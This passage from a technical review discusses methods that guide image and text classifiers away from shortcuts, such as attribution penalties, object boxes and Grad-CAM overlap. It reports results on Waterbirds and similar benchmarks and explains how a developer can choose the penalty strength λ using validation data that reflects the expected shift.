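Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 consistently reduces misclassifications by 20%. Based on average accuracy, the best version for each of these datasets reduces them by between 8% (skin lesions) and 55% (digits). A developer who had to choose a version in advance might gain less. Rand-R4 was best on the skin lesions, but on the leaves its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. Cert-R4 did best on three datasets but does not scale to the language model used for the film reviews.

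On a sixth dataset, made up of ordinary photographs, the penalty in Adv-R4 changed what the network relied on without lowering accuracy. Accuracy was 99.1%, the same as with ordinary training, while the score for relative sensitivity to the core regions of the image rose from 48.5 to 68.5.

The method worked even when only 20% of the training examples had marks. Among marking errors, marks that were too large hurt the results most because they also covered core features, while marks that were too small had little effect.

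### Boxes and heat maps

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, mark the relevant part of an image with a rectangular box around the object. Their preferred penalty falls as the share of positive attribution inside the box rises. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected the results. This is compatible with Ghitu and colleagues' finding about large marks, because enlarging a box around the object shrinks the area the penalty acts on. Together, the two results suggest that penalising too little of the background does less harm than penalising part of the object.

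On two standard collections of everyday photographs, guidance improved the attributions but usually lowered F1. Rao and colleagues explain that the training and test images were alike, so an object's surroundings helped to identify it in both. For example, a person in the picture makes a bicycle more likely. F1 rose in some configurations, by up to 1.4 percentage points.

Guidance helped more when the background was misleading. In Waterbirds-100, every water bird in the training images appears over water and every land bird over land, but the backgrounds vary in the test images. Guidance with boxes for only 1% of the training images raised accuracy on water birds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is still only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%.

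They also reversed the task, using the area outside the boxes to train networks to recognise the background. Since bird and background always match in training, the images and labels were effectively the same as before. Guidance again raised worst-group accuracy, from 56.6% to 62.8%. The labels fit both the bird and the background, so the information about which one was the target concept had to come from the boxes.

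Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, propose training one classifier to predict the label and another to predict a confounder, such as the background, while penalising overlap between the two classifiers' heat maps. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer according to how strongly the output responds to them. Every training image needs a label for the confounder, but not a box marking where it is.

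The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.3% on a difficult set of computer-generated dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and test, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training and 55.4% for the best other method. The evidence is limited because the result comes from three runs with a standard deviation of nearly nine points. Other ways of measuring the overlap gave accuracies from 38% to 64%.

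Some of the method's success comes from balanced sampling, which draws equally from every combination of label and confounder. In a preliminary test on pictures of water birds and land birds, the version that later did best on the dogs had a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% with balanced sampling and 53.4% without it. Medina and colleagues do not report results for a network trained with balanced sampling but no penalty, which would show how much the penalty contributed. On the dog pictures, another method with the same balanced sampling reached only 54.4%, so the penalty probably helped there.

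The overlap can also shrink while the label classifier continues to use the background, because training adjusts both classifiers and may only move the confounder classifier's map away from the background. Separate regions are also a poor goal when the concept and the confounder occupy the same pixels, as they did in photographs of celebrities where the task was to recognise hair colour and the confounder was gender.

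### λ must suit the data that the classifier will meet

Choosing λ by accuracy on ordinary validation data favours networks that use the shortcut. In the yes/no question calculation, the network that used the shortcut was right on 80% of familiar questions and 20% of reversed ones, while the network that used the image was right on about 73% of each. Ordinary validation would therefore select λ = 0.

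Even a small share of shifted examples can change this choice. If a share p of the validation questions have reversed answers, the network that relies on the shortcut has an accuracy of 0.8 − 0.6p. The other network stays at about 0.73, so it is more accurate once p exceeds about 12%. The best λ therefore depends on how often the developer expects the shortcut to fail in use.

Heo and colleagues validated their digit networks on images with misleading decoys, like those in the test. Medina and colleagues chose networks by the mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy on validation data. Both procedures suit a developer who knows which shift to expect. The published results therefore show what the methods achieve with well-chosen settings, and a developer without such validation data may do worse.

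Without shifted data, a developer can look for exceptions to the shortcut in the ordinary validation set. Suppose this set has 1,000 images from two equally common classes, and the shortcut matches the label in 95% of them. Each class then has about 25 exceptions. If accuracy on one class's exceptions is 80%, the standard error is eight percentage points, which is too large to distinguish between similar values of λ. The Waterbirds-100 validation set has no exceptions.

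A developer can also create the shift by editing validation examples, for instance by swapping identity words or replacing the background, as Heo and colleagues did in their test on leaves. The edits must not change the correct label. This is feasible when the proxy is a coloured patch but difficult when it is a dialect.

Another option is to compare several penalty strengths before choosing one. Rao and colleagues trained each configuration with three values of λ and kept every network that no other network beat on both classification and attribution. This comparison shows how much accuracy is lost for each improvement in attribution. It does not show which trade-off is right, and if the attribution scores come from the same method that the penalty uses, they may improve without any change in what the network relies on.

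A developer also can't assume that a value of λ that works on one task will work on another. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC on coloured digits by nearly 0.9, but on MultiNLI, values above 0.01 harmed predictions.

For a comment filter, the most useful validation data may be a small sample from the site where the filter will run. If careful annotators label 200 comments that contain the listed words, the standard error at 80% accuracy is just under three percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal large differences between values of λ. The sample should include both ordinary mentions and insults to show whether a stronger penalty reduces false alarms by making the filter miss abuse.
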